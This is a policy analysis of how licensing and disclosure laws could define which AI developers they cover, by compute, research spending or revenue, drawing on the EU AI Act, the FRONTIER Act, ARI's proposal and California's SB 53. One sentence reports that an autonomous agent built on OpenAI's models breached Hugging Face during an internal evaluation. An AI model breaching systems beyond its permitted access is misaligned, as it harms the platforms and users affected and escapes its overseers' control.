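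Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a firm modifying it would have to add about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to become a provider. But developers often keep their training compute secret. If a modifier can't find or estimate the figure, the Commission instead sets the cutoff at a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. A firm that modified a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B, but couldn't find or estimate its training compute, would therefore become a provider after about a quarter as much additional training.

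A firm that modifies a general-purpose model without systemic risk this heavily need only document its own changes and new data. If the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified version does too, and the firm must notify the Commission and take on all the extra duties for such models.

The Commission admits that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's training compute, and it calls the test forward-looking. Pistillo and Villalobos found measurable gains at about 15 percent, which suggests that a firm could noticeably improve a model without being covered by the rule. A licensing system with a test this lenient would probably need a supplement, such as a list of dangerous abilities that no firm may add without permission.

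### Which numbers are law

The EU has substantively amended the Act once. The Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission's copies of Articles 51 and 52, consolidated to that date, show no changes and still contain the 10^25 threshold, so the Commission had not replaced it by then through a delegated act (a measure by which the Commission adjusts details of a law).

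| Rule | Number | Where it is set | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | More than 10^23 FLOP, with language, image or video output | Guidelines | Commission |
| Presumption of systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | Article 51 | Commission, by delegated act |
| Deadline for notifying | Two weeks | Article 52 | EU legislators |
| Wait before asking for reassessment | Six months | Article 52 | EU legislators |
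| Modifier becomes a provider | More than a third of the original compute | Guidelines | Commission |

The Commission can thus adjust every compute figure without a new law, and Article 51 requires it to update the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. An international license would need a similar mechanism, because its threshold would soon be obsolete if members had to renegotiate the treaty for each change. But governments might hesitate to give an international agency that power if the threshold determined whether their own companies could train a model at all.

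### When the provider is not the one who trained the model

The provider may never have run a training job, because the definition includes anyone who "has" a model developed. In the Commission's examples, if company A hires company B to build a model and then sells it under A's name, A is the provider. A consortium's provider is usually its coordinator, though the Commission decides case by case.

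If a developer supplies its model only outside the EU, and a customer outside the EU builds it into an app that it sells in the EU, the Commission regards the model as placed on the EU market and the original developer as its provider. If the developer has clearly excluded distribution and use in the EU, the customer becomes the provider instead.

The EU definition of a provider suits product law, where someone within the regulator's reach has to be responsible for what Europeans buy. It works poorly for a license, because the provider may have had no control over the training. A license based on this definition would have to drop the reference to the market and cover whoever controls the training, with an added rule for work done under contract.

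### Models that never reach the market

A developer can train a very capable model and keep it in-house. Before anyone outside has bought access, staff might use the model to write software or run experiments, and a thief might steal it. Article 3 of the AI Act excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Article 2(6) excludes models that developers build and use solely for scientific research, as gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024) explains.

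The Commission treats a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that ranks results for a public search engine would presumably count, unlike one that drafts the minutes of staff meetings. A model that a laboratory uses to write code for its next model is harder to classify, because that work is arguably both research and essential to the eventual product.

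The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), an earlier set of answers, relied on recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. Under the recital, use of a model is exempt from the duties only if it is purely internal, isn't essential to a product or service for others, and doesn't affect people's rights. Models with systemic risk don't qualify for this exception. This may not close the gap for the most powerful models, because a recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create duties by itself, and the binding definition of a provider still requires placing the model on the market. The Commission's instructions on notification address firms that train a model "with a view to placing it on the market". A developer that trained a model with 10^26 FLOP and never supplied it to Europe could therefore argue that it isn't a provider, and only the Court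 of Justice could settle the question.

Releasing a model to selected customers is different from keeping it in-house. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* reports that Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to vetted partners because it feared misuse in cybercrime. The Commission lists copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure as an example of placing it on the market, so a single customer in the EU would probably be enough for a restricted model to be covered. A developer whose partners were all outside the EU would not be covered.

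If a developer intends to sell in Europe, its duties apply during training too. The Commission counts a model's life cycle from the start of its large pretraining run, and providers of models with systemic risk must manage risks and security throughout. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, defended the Act in October 2026 partly by saying that it covers this whole life cycle. How the duties work before release is less clear. The Commission had promised to clarify this, but Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) found no significant explanation in the final guidelines.

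The EU can accept some of these problems because it aims to regulate a market. Licensing, however, has to apply to developers before training, when outsiders cannot verify whether they plan to release the model and those plans may change. Placing a model on the market would work better as the trigger for a separate permission to sell it.

### A status that changes with the model

The EU attaches duties to each model, so one company can have different duties for different models. The invented firm has the basic duties for its chatbot and the heavier ones for its successor. If the Commission accepts the firm's arguments about the successor, it will have only the basic duties for both, even though its staff, computers and plans have not changed. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, while models released since then had to comply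 from the start.

If the Commission designated a model as posing systemic risk under the Annex XIII criteria, the provider can ask for a reassessment. Article 52 offers no such procedure for a model that crossed the 10^25 FLOP threshold and later fell behind the frontier. Its provider can argue against the classification when it notifies the Commission, but after that it mostly depends on the Commission raising the threshold.

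If a license were required only while a developer had a covered model on the market, a developer could withdraw its last large model while preparing a bigger one and might not need a license in the meantime. It would still have everything that made it capable of dangerous work. A license for the organization would have to last through such gaps.

### How the Commission treats small providers

A company of any size can be a provider under the Act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended text still applies to any provider placing a general-purpose model on the EU market. The Omnibus also added small mid-cap companies, which are somewhat larger than small and medium-sized enterprises, to the firms that the Act's innovation measures particularly aim to help.

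The Commission spares small organizations mainly through its choice of thresholds. After a public consultation in 2025, it changed its proposed test for general-purpose models and settled on 10^23 FLOP. Several of its earlier reference models had used less, but it decided they were not typical of what the Act should cover because academic groups and nonprofits had trained them purely for research. The Commission's *General FAQ* also presents the one-third test as a way to let the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive burden.

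Developers that release a model under a free and open-source license are exempt from preparing technical documentation and, if they are based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. They lose the exemptions if they charge for the model or if it poses systemic risk.

A small firm that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP gets little relief. The Commission promised "particular consideration" to firms that had not released a model with systemic risk before August 2025, but that concerns their first efforts to comply and doesn't exempt them. In 2024 the Commission could reasonably expect few small firms to pass the threshold, because it estimated that such a model cost tens of millions of euros. By Heim and Koessler's figures, though, renting the computing for a 10^25 FLOP run would cost only about $3.5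 million in 2026. In October 2026 the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, to questions about their safety and security measures, according to Arab48. Being questioned doesn't imply that a company broke the rules, but the Commission questioned far more companies than the twelve developers on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP.

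## Covering developers by what they spend on compute and research

Under the EU rules, a company's duties start and stop as its models change. In a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a developer's duties instead begin once it spends a certain amount on AI research, regardless of which models it has trained.

The idea comes from banking. American agencies regulate banks and insurers largely as firms, but they approve medicines one product at a time. A drug's maker can do little to make it more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A failure in a bank's procedures, however, can quickly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate released models and the developer has to keep watching for them.

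### Dangers that no single model carries

Suppose a developer discovers a much better training method but guards it badly, and a foreign government steals it to build powerful models. A rule about the developer's models would not address this, because the theft doesn't change those models. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a firm that fails to vet its new employees, one of whom sabotages its safety systems, and a firm that quietly abolishes the internal body meant to prevent such failures.

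Other dangers come from models working together. Developers increasingly split a hard task among many copies of a small model, which may have been trained with too little compute to be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that hundreds of small models running in parallel are safer than one large one. Two different models can also be dangerous in combination, for example if one is a skilled autonomous agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and the other is much weaker but has that knowledge.

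Developers can also cause harm with models they have not released. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began during an internal evaluation of an unreleased model.

These examples are good reasons to give the whole firm duties, which a license for developers would do anyway, but they are weaker evidence for using spending as the criterion. As Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge, a law could cover any firm that has trained one model above 10^26 operations and then regulate everything the firm does. They call this a sensible intermediate step.

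Their case for using spending as the criterion is more practical. The list of frontier companies and the amounts they spend change more slowly than the technology, and legislators who aren't engineers can follow both. A high threshold also exempts start-ups and lets a small agency concentrate on a few firms. Coverage applies to the firm, so nobody has to decide when a modified model becomes a new one.

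### A sample rule with a $1 billion threshold

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer two definitions to show how a statute might work. The first covers research, meaning any activity intended to develop or train advanced AI models on extensive and diverse data, with the "express or foreseeable aim" of enabling them to do a wide range of intellectual tasks. The models must also be meant to solve problems in many fields and to adapt or reason about as well as a typical person, or better.

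The second definition covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the prior calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that this is only an illustration. Lawmakers could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or combine the two.

The rule works for licensing because it counts planned spending. A new company that raised $3 billion in January would need a license before it spent the money, even though it had spent nothing the year before. Its budgets and computing contracts would show how much it planned to spend. A developer could budget $950 million and discover in October that it needed more, so the rule would also have to require developers to apply before signing any contract that takes their total past $1 billion.

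The definition of research requires a judgment about purpose instead of a count of operations. A chatbot developer is clearly covered. A carmaker whose driving software also learns to follow spoken instructions and explain its decisions is a harder case, because lawyers could argue over how general the carmaker's aims are.

### How the FRONTIER Act counts spending

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would put a spending test into American law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 with four other members, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it went to two House committees. A June draft covered companies that had trained a frontier model and had annual revenue of at least $500 million, Tech Policy Press reported. By July the sponsors had added the spending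 test and cut the revenue requirement for the lower of two size tiers to a small fraction of that amount.

The bill defines "AI-related development expenditures" as "amounts paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce" that are attributable to "artificial intelligence development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation". These amounts count whether the company records them all at once or spreads them over several years in its accounts or tax returns ("without regard to whether such amounts are expensed, capitalized, deducted, or amortized").

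To be in any tier, a company must have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. On the first day of each month, the company totals its revenue and its spending over the preceding 36 months, including those of its affiliates. It must pass both tests to enter a higher tier.

| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI-related development expenditures over 36 months | Main duties added |
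|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model, report safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, register |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed outside organization to assess its safety measures continuously |

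Companies in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The $1 billion threshold is lower than it looks beside Ball and Ramakrishnan's, because it covers three years of spending, or about $333 million a year.

Registration is the part that most resembles a license. A large frontier developer would need to have a current disclosure statement on file and pay a fee to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, and would owe $10,000 for each day it did so without meeting these requirements. But it would only have to file the statement, which covers little beyond the developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts. Congress would have to give an official the power to refuse registration to turn this into a license.

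Unlike the Carnegie rule, the bill's size tests count only what a company has already spent and earned. A new company that had just raised $3 billion would become a frontier developer when it began a large enough run, but it would not become a large frontier developer until it had spent $1 billion and earned $50 million. That delay is tolerable for a yearly audit, but a license requirement based on the same test would often apply only after the run it was meant to review.

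The clause about bookkeeping stops a developer from lowering its figure by spreading costs over more years in its accounts. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending from press reports of documents that the company had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which meant OpenAI had incurred $2 billion for research, and put the total at about $5 billion. Had it assumed three years, the total would have been $6 billion.

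Two other parts of the wording might cause trouble. The bill defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, in each case "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, which would be the easiest place to move spending. The omission is probably a drafting error. Spending on security and evaluation also counts toward the threshold, so a developer that does more safety work moves closer to the next tier. Excluding that spending might be worse, because developers could then classify almost any experiment on a model as an evaluation.

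The bill had not become law by late November 2026. Trahan published an outline of a revised version on 19 November, according to Broadband Breakfast, but had not released its text.

### ARI's $100 million test

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, proposed a much lower figure in August 2026. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover developers that have trained or begun to train a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million in the past year on "aggregate training of AI models". SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, applied the same $100 million to a single model rather than to all of a developer's training.

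ARI wants to limit its plan to "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers", but whether the spending test would help depends on what a large run costs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate this by dividing the operations in a run by the number that one chip completes in an hour, then multiplying by the chip's hourly rent. For most models they assume a chip rated at 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second that achieves 15 to 35 percent of that speed in pretraining and rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Under these assumptions, a run of 10^26 operations costs between about $120 million and $560 million.

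If those figures are right, any developer that completed such a run in the past year would already have spent $100 million, and ARI's second test would exclude almost no one except developers that had stopped training large models. Heim and Koessler's figures imply that a run would cost only about $35 million in 2026, so the test would exempt a developer that made one or two a year and spent little on anything else. ARI proposes that the regulator review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule, and the spending threshold probably needs regular review too.

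### Where the compute money goes

ARI's blueprint leaves open whether "aggregate training" includes experiments, which could change who is covered. Before the final run that produces a released model, a developer tests ideas at smaller scales, generates synthetic data and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated how much of the compute spending at MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI went to final runs. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, disclosed their research and development (R&D) spending on compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. For OpenAI, Denain and Wu used Epoch's estimate for 2024.

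The dollar amounts for final runs in the table below are calculated from their percentages. The last two columns apply ARI's spending test but not its compute test.

| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Spending on final runs | Above $100 million, counting final runs only? | Above $100 million, counting all R&D compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million | Yes | Yes |
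| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million | No | Yes |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million | No | Yes |

The percentages are rough because Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released about three months later, and estimated the cost of most final runs from operation counts. One video model accounts for about 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and without it the share of the company's spending that went to final runs falls to about 12 percent. Even so, final runs account for a minority of spending at all three companies, which differ greatly in size and work in two countries.

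A coverage rule based on the largest run therefore ignores most of what a developer spends on compute for research, and can make a developer look smaller while its spending grows. The final run for GPT-5 took less compute than the one for GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included. OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

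Both years together come to $14 billion, which would pass the FRONTIER Act's $10 billion test on compute alone.

### Chips that a firm owns, rents or gets as credit

Developers can report very different spending for the same work because those that rent chips pay month by month, while those that buy them pay at the start for chips they use for years. Epoch AI uses $2 an hour as the general rate for renting an NVIDIA H100, so renting one around the clock for three years costs about $52,600. Buying one cost about $31,000 in 2025, assuming a price of $500,000 for 16. Over 36 months, a developer would reach $1 billion in spending by renting about 19,000 chips or buying about 32,000. The gap would narrow if the rule also counted spending on electricity, buildings and networks.

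Published accounts don't always include everything a developer spends on research compute. MiniMax rents all its research compute, so its disclosed figure should be complete. Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment, but Denain and Wu point out that its disclosed figure includes only fees paid to outside computing services. They think the omission is small because Z.ai seems to do most of its research on rented machines. The same omission would be very large for a company like Google, which runs its own data centers.

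Lawmakers could treat developers that own their chips the same as those that rent them by valuing all compute at rental prices. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI systems to slow down or stop, does this for individual systems. It would cover a system only if the compute used to train it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. If an operator offers the system to others, the bill would apply only if the operator also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

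Market prices would help with cloud credits too. Suppose a cloud company invests $600 million in a start-up, $400 million of it as free computing. The start-up might argue that it never "paid or incurred" the $400 million, although it used that much computing. A rule that values the computing a developer uses would count the $400 million regardless of the form of payment. The regulator would have to publish a reference price, since the choice of price within the $1.50 to $3.00 range that Denain and Wu use could double a developer's total.

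### Salaries and shared computers

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule counts all spending on covered research, including researchers' pay. The FRONTIER Act's definition presumably does too, though the bill doesn't mention salaries. AI companies pay partly in shares, and a company could argue that shares are not an amount "paid". Epoch AI includes stock-based pay when it breaks down company expenses, but it could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from the company's other spending. A regulator with access to payroll could separate them, but would then have to decide how much of each engineer's time went to research.

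Counting only compute would remove this problem, but it would favor companies that spend heavily on people to find more efficient methods, which is one way to build a capable model with little hardware.

Computing costs are harder than staff costs to divide between research and serving customers. A developer may train a model on a set of chips one day and use them to answer customers' questions the next. OpenAI told investors that it spent $1.8 billion running models for users in 2024, separate from its spending on training and research, but Epoch AI could not tell how the company distinguished training from research. That distinction doesn't matter for a license if both count toward coverage. The line between research and serving customers matters more, because a developer has reasons to shift costs from one category to the other. When a customer's conversation with a model later becomes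 training data, the same computing serves both purposes.

The company that owns the chips may also be different from the one doing the research. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX has built large data centers and rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's rent is clearly spending on its own AI development. What SpaceX paid for the same chips is arguably also "attributable to" AI development, since the FRONTIER Act's definition doesn't specify whose development it means. Licensing rules should count only the spending of whoever directs the research, or they will count the same chips twice.

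Most of these disputes could change a developer's total by perhaps a factor of two. OpenAI spent about 35 times as much on R&D compute in 2024 as MiniMax spent in its reported year, so a threshold between them would separate the two under almost any accounting rule. The details become important when other developers' spending starts to fall within that gap, and a license requirement gives companies just below the threshold a reason to dispute every item.

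### Counting operations per year instead of dollars

A fixed dollar threshold covers more companies as spending and general prices rise, but each dollar buys more compute every year. Under Denain and Wu's middle assumptions, with chips rented at $2 an hour and running at 25 percent of their rated speed, $1 billion buys about 4.5 × 10^26 operations. On the price trend that Heim and Koessler report, it would buy twice as much about two years later. A developer that does the same amount of research each year could drop out of coverage because its costs had fallen.

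A rule could instead count all the operations a developer uses for research and training in a year. This total doesn't depend on prices, exchange rates or who owns the chips. It also avoids several disputes over the size of a single run, because it includes generating synthetic data, repeating work after a crash and running experiments that fail.

Developers may not know the total, however. Chips sit idle between experiments, jobs fail and engineers stop runs to fix errors. Denain and Wu warn that, as a result, a dollar spent on experiments probably yields fewer operations than one spent on a final run. Chip-hours are much easier to record, since cloud companies bill for them. The regulator could multiply chip-hours by each chip's rated speed to find the maximum number of operations the developer could have performed.

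The rule would also need to define a chip's rated speed, because chips work faster on less precise numbers. Denain and Wu use a rating about 50 percent higher for the one MiniMax model trained in a less precise format. If developers could choose the format, they would choose the slower rating to lower their compute count.

Outsiders can check chip-hours to some extent. OpenAI has disclosed the total electric power capacity of its data centers, and Epoch AI used that figure to estimate a chip count of about 1.7 million. Such an estimate would be enough to catch a developer that reported a tenth of its real capacity. An inspector would still need the developer's own records to find out how much of that capacity goes to research.

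Neither unit solves the problem of better algorithms, which cut both the cost and the number of operations that the same work takes.

### Cheap developers, divided firms and harmless research

MiniMax and Z.ai would both fall far below a $1 billion annual threshold. Their compute spending alone is also below the yearly rate that the FRONTIER Act's large tier implies. Missing companies like these may be the most serious weakness of a spending test, because a company can skip some of the leaders' experiments by reading their papers, hearing rumors about what worked or training on the output of their models. Denain and Wu note Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. If most of the leaders' money goes to finding out what works, a follower might match their results for a fraction of the cost.

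The evidence that followers can copy leading companies cheaply is mixed. A company that copies should need fewer experiments, so a larger share of its compute should go to final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Epoch AI is skeptical that copying favors small spenders much, since both MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final runs. Leading companies can also copy followers, especially when the followers publish their models.

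Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities might spread to developers well behind the frontier. They argue that a rule for frontier companies would still be necessary, even if it was no longer enough, because those companies would still pose distinctive risks. They admit that they don't have "any very good answer" for the other developers. A second spending rule with a lower threshold might work if only a manageable number of firms could build the dangerous systems. Otherwise governments might have to restrict the use and possession of powerful models, which Ball and Ramakrishnan think would threaten personal liberty and might achieve little without close cooperation between countries.

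That reply has the same weakness as a moving compute threshold. It suits a law meant to gather information, but a license should also stop dangerous work by developers that spend little. Lowering the threshold to $100 million a year in spending on R&D compute would cover both Chinese firms, but also an unknown number of others whose work is probably harmless.

A developer could also try to avoid coverage by splitting $1.5 billion of spending among three companies that spend $500 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that American law already has ways of dealing with this. Courts can hold owners responsible for a company that is only a shell, and bankruptcy judges can pool the assets of related firms. Labor law can treat connected businesses as one employer, and banking rules look for common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies can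 credibly claim to be at the frontier.

The FRONTIER Act adds up the spending of affiliates. This is convincing for companies with the same owner, but less convincing when three unrelated firms each put $400 million into a joint project that none of them controls, because those firms are not affiliates. Licensing rules could instead count the whole cost of a shared project toward each participant's spending, or require the project itself to hold the license. Either rule would need to define a project, and participants would have reason to describe one project as several.

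A spending test may also cover large companies whose research is harmless. A drug company could spend $1 billion on models that predict how proteins fold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition would exclude it, because such models don't aim at a wide range of intellectual tasks. The FRONTIER Act counts spending on any kind of AI but would exclude that company unless it had also trained a general-purpose model above 10^26 operations. Once a company had trained such a model, the Act would count all its AI spending, including on protein models or advertising, which might move it into a higher tier.

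The remaining false positives would be companies that spend heavily on general-purpose research without building anything dangerous, perhaps because their methods don't work. Regulators couldn't identify these companies in advance from their budgets, so the companies would have to wait for a license along with the most capable developers.

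## Covering developers by revenue

Every company already calculates its revenue, the money it earns from customers, whereas lawmakers have to define research spending from scratch. California made revenue the second step of SB 53's coverage rule. A frontier developer's revenue determines how heavy its duties are and whether the state can fine it for ignoring them.

### The two steps in SB 53

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. That total includes computing power the developer "intends to use" as well as what it has already used, so an unfinished run counts if the developer plans to exceed the threshold (*California SB 53 September 2025*, in AGORA's database of AI laws, 2025).

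A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Publish a short report giving release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Summarize risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
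| Safety policy | No duty | Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it yearly |
| Models used in-house | No regular reports | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Nothing further |
| Employees who raise safety concerns | Do not retaliate or silence them | Run an anonymous internal reporting channel |
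| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The civil penalties section of California's act covers only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law, but the act gives the Attorney General no fine to seek. Employees of a smaller developer can still sue over retaliation. For the act's other requirements, California mostly has to rely on the company to comply voluntarily.

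### How the number reached $500 million

SB 53 originally had no revenue test. When the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) analyzed it in April 2025, the bill mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. It applied to developers that had trained a model with computing power costing at least $100 million. By early July its author, Senator Wiener, had added duties to publish safety documents and replaced the cost test with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

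In its July analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) cited the warning by Governor Newsom's expert group that compute works best as a first filter. To avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, Wiener agreed to add a second test to his bill, annual gross revenue above $100 million. The committee noted that Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its own proposal.

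The expert group, Bommasani and colleagues, doubted that compute alone could identify the right developers. Covering developers by revenue was an odd response, because a company's sales are an even less direct measure of what its models can do. The group's report also called general tests of company size "generally undesirable".

At that stage, a developer had duties only if it met both tests. One California Legislature analysis describes a version of the bill that still had a single class of "large developers" and a $500 million threshold, so lawmakers probably raised the threshold before they added a lower tier. The bill had two tiers by the amendments of 5 September.

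The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the increase that month among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes dropped independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The committee did not explain why the threshold should be $500 million rather than $200 million or $1 billion. When reporters asked Wiener about the late amendments just after the bill passed, he said he could not recall the details, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

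The September changes reduced the duties of some smaller companies and added duties for others. A developer with $300 million in revenue that has trained a model above 10^26 operations would have had the full duties under the July version and now has only the basic ones. A developer with $60 million that has trained such a model would have had no duties under the July version and now has the basic ones.

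The legislature knew that the threshold might leave out dangerous developers. It conceded in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that this may require another law.

### New York, Illinois and the federal draft

New York and Illinois have adopted California's approach. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and a draft federal bill in June 2026, when SB 315 was still awaiting the governor's signature. All three state texts use a revenue test only for the category of large frontier developers, which they define in largely the same way.

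The federal draft, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), proposed that only companies earning more than $50 million a year, including their affiliates' revenue, should qualify as frontier developers. It kept the threshold for a large frontier developer at $500 million.

| Text | Minimum revenue for a frontier developer | Revenue test for a large frontier developer | Usual deadline for reporting incidents | Highest fines |
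|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | None | More than $500 million | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | None | Largely the same | 72 hours | $3 million for repeat violations |
| SB 315 | None | Largely the same | 72 hours | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Federal draft, June 2026 | More than $50 million | More than $500 million | 15 days | $1 million per violation, each day counting separately |

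New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to keep up-to-date ownership information on file with a state agency, and Illinois requires independent audits. The federal draft would have required an audit within a year of enactment and every six months after that.

The draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, and Future of Privacy Forum expected the ban to affect laws like California's most. Because the draft also had a $50 million revenue minimum, a developer with a very large model and $40 million in revenue could have lost its duties in California without gaining any federal ones. Obernolte and Trahan dropped the minimum from the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced the following month.

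### Why lawmakers like revenue

Revenue is familiar and comparatively easy to check. Companies report it to tax authorities, and auditors examine the accounts of companies listed on a stock exchange. A company also knows last year's revenue before it begins this year's training run, although a fast-growing company's current revenue can be much higher.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to the law's definitions each year, to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A revenue test does well on all three, probably better than a test based on research spending would.

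The act doesn't fully use this advantage, because it doesn't define gross revenues or require developers to report theirs to the state. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advises companies to work out for themselves whether their models and revenues meet the definitions.

Disputes could easily arise over how to count a corporate group's revenue. Suppose a parent company sells $400 million of software a year and pays its own AI laboratory $150 million for research. The two companies' gross revenues total $550 million, but the group's accounts would leave out the internal payment and show $400 million. The act does not specify which figure counts, and the choice determines whether the laboratory has to publish a safety framework. A license rule should use the figure in the group's consolidated accounts, which auditors already check.

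The other main argument is that revenue identifies the companies that can bear the cost of regulation. In a letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and should not face unnecessary burdens. The first reason doesn't apply to companies that meet the compute test, because they have all trained a very large model or started to.

The second reason is better, but revenue is a poor measure of ability to pay. A 10^26 run costs tens of millions of dollars even on the lowest estimate, and a company that can afford one can surely afford to write a safety policy, whatever it earns. Yearly outside audits would cost more than writing a policy, and a small developer might reasonably ask for relief from them.

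Revenue may also indicate how many people use a company's models, and so how many people a faulty model could harm. The EU can consider this more directly, since one criterion in Annex XIII is whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. The number of customers matters less for a license to develop models, because unreleased models can cause harm too.

### A laboratory with investors and no customers

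The new company described earlier raises $3 billion in January, spends $200 million on a training run above 10^26 operations, and sells nothing. Money from selling shares isn't revenue, so SB 53 would treat the company as an ordinary frontier developer. It would have to publish a short report if it released the model, but would face no civil penalty for failing to report an incident. The June federal draft would not have covered the company.

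A revenue test gives such a company a reason to delay selling its model. The incentive is small under a disclosure law, since $500 million in sales is worth far more than the paperwork costs. It would be stronger if crossing the threshold meant the company needed permission to train. The company could stay below the threshold and keep using its models in-house, where outsiders see the least of what the models do.

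Nonprofit laboratories raise the opposite problem, because charities normally record donations as revenue. A laboratory that received $600 million in gifts might therefore be a large frontier developer, while one that raised $600 million from shareholders would not, even though the source of the money has nothing to do with the risk.

### A laboratory that belongs to a state

SB 53 applies to any "person" who trains a frontier model but doesn't define the word, so it is unclear whether a government agency is covered. The federal draft uses "entity", which is a little broader. The EU's definition of a provider explicitly includes public authorities and agencies.

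If the rule did apply to a state laboratory, the laboratory's own revenue would never reach $500 million, because its budget comes from taxes and it may sell nothing. But the state controls the laboratory, which would arguably make the state an affiliate, and nearly every national government collects more than $500 million a year. Depending on how a court read the definition, either no state laboratory or almost all of them would count as large, regardless of what they do.

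The definitions of catastrophic risk in SB 53 and the federal draft also exclude risks from lawful activity of the US federal government. Countries that modeled an international license on American law would have to decide whether every other government should get the same exception.

### Developers that give their models away

Opponents of SB 53 used DeepSeek, which releases its models for anyone to download, as their main example of a developer that a size test would miss. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued in a joint letter to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the law should focus on the model's risk and disregard the developer's size. They quoted the expert group's warning that tests based on a developer's size "may inadvertently ignore key players".

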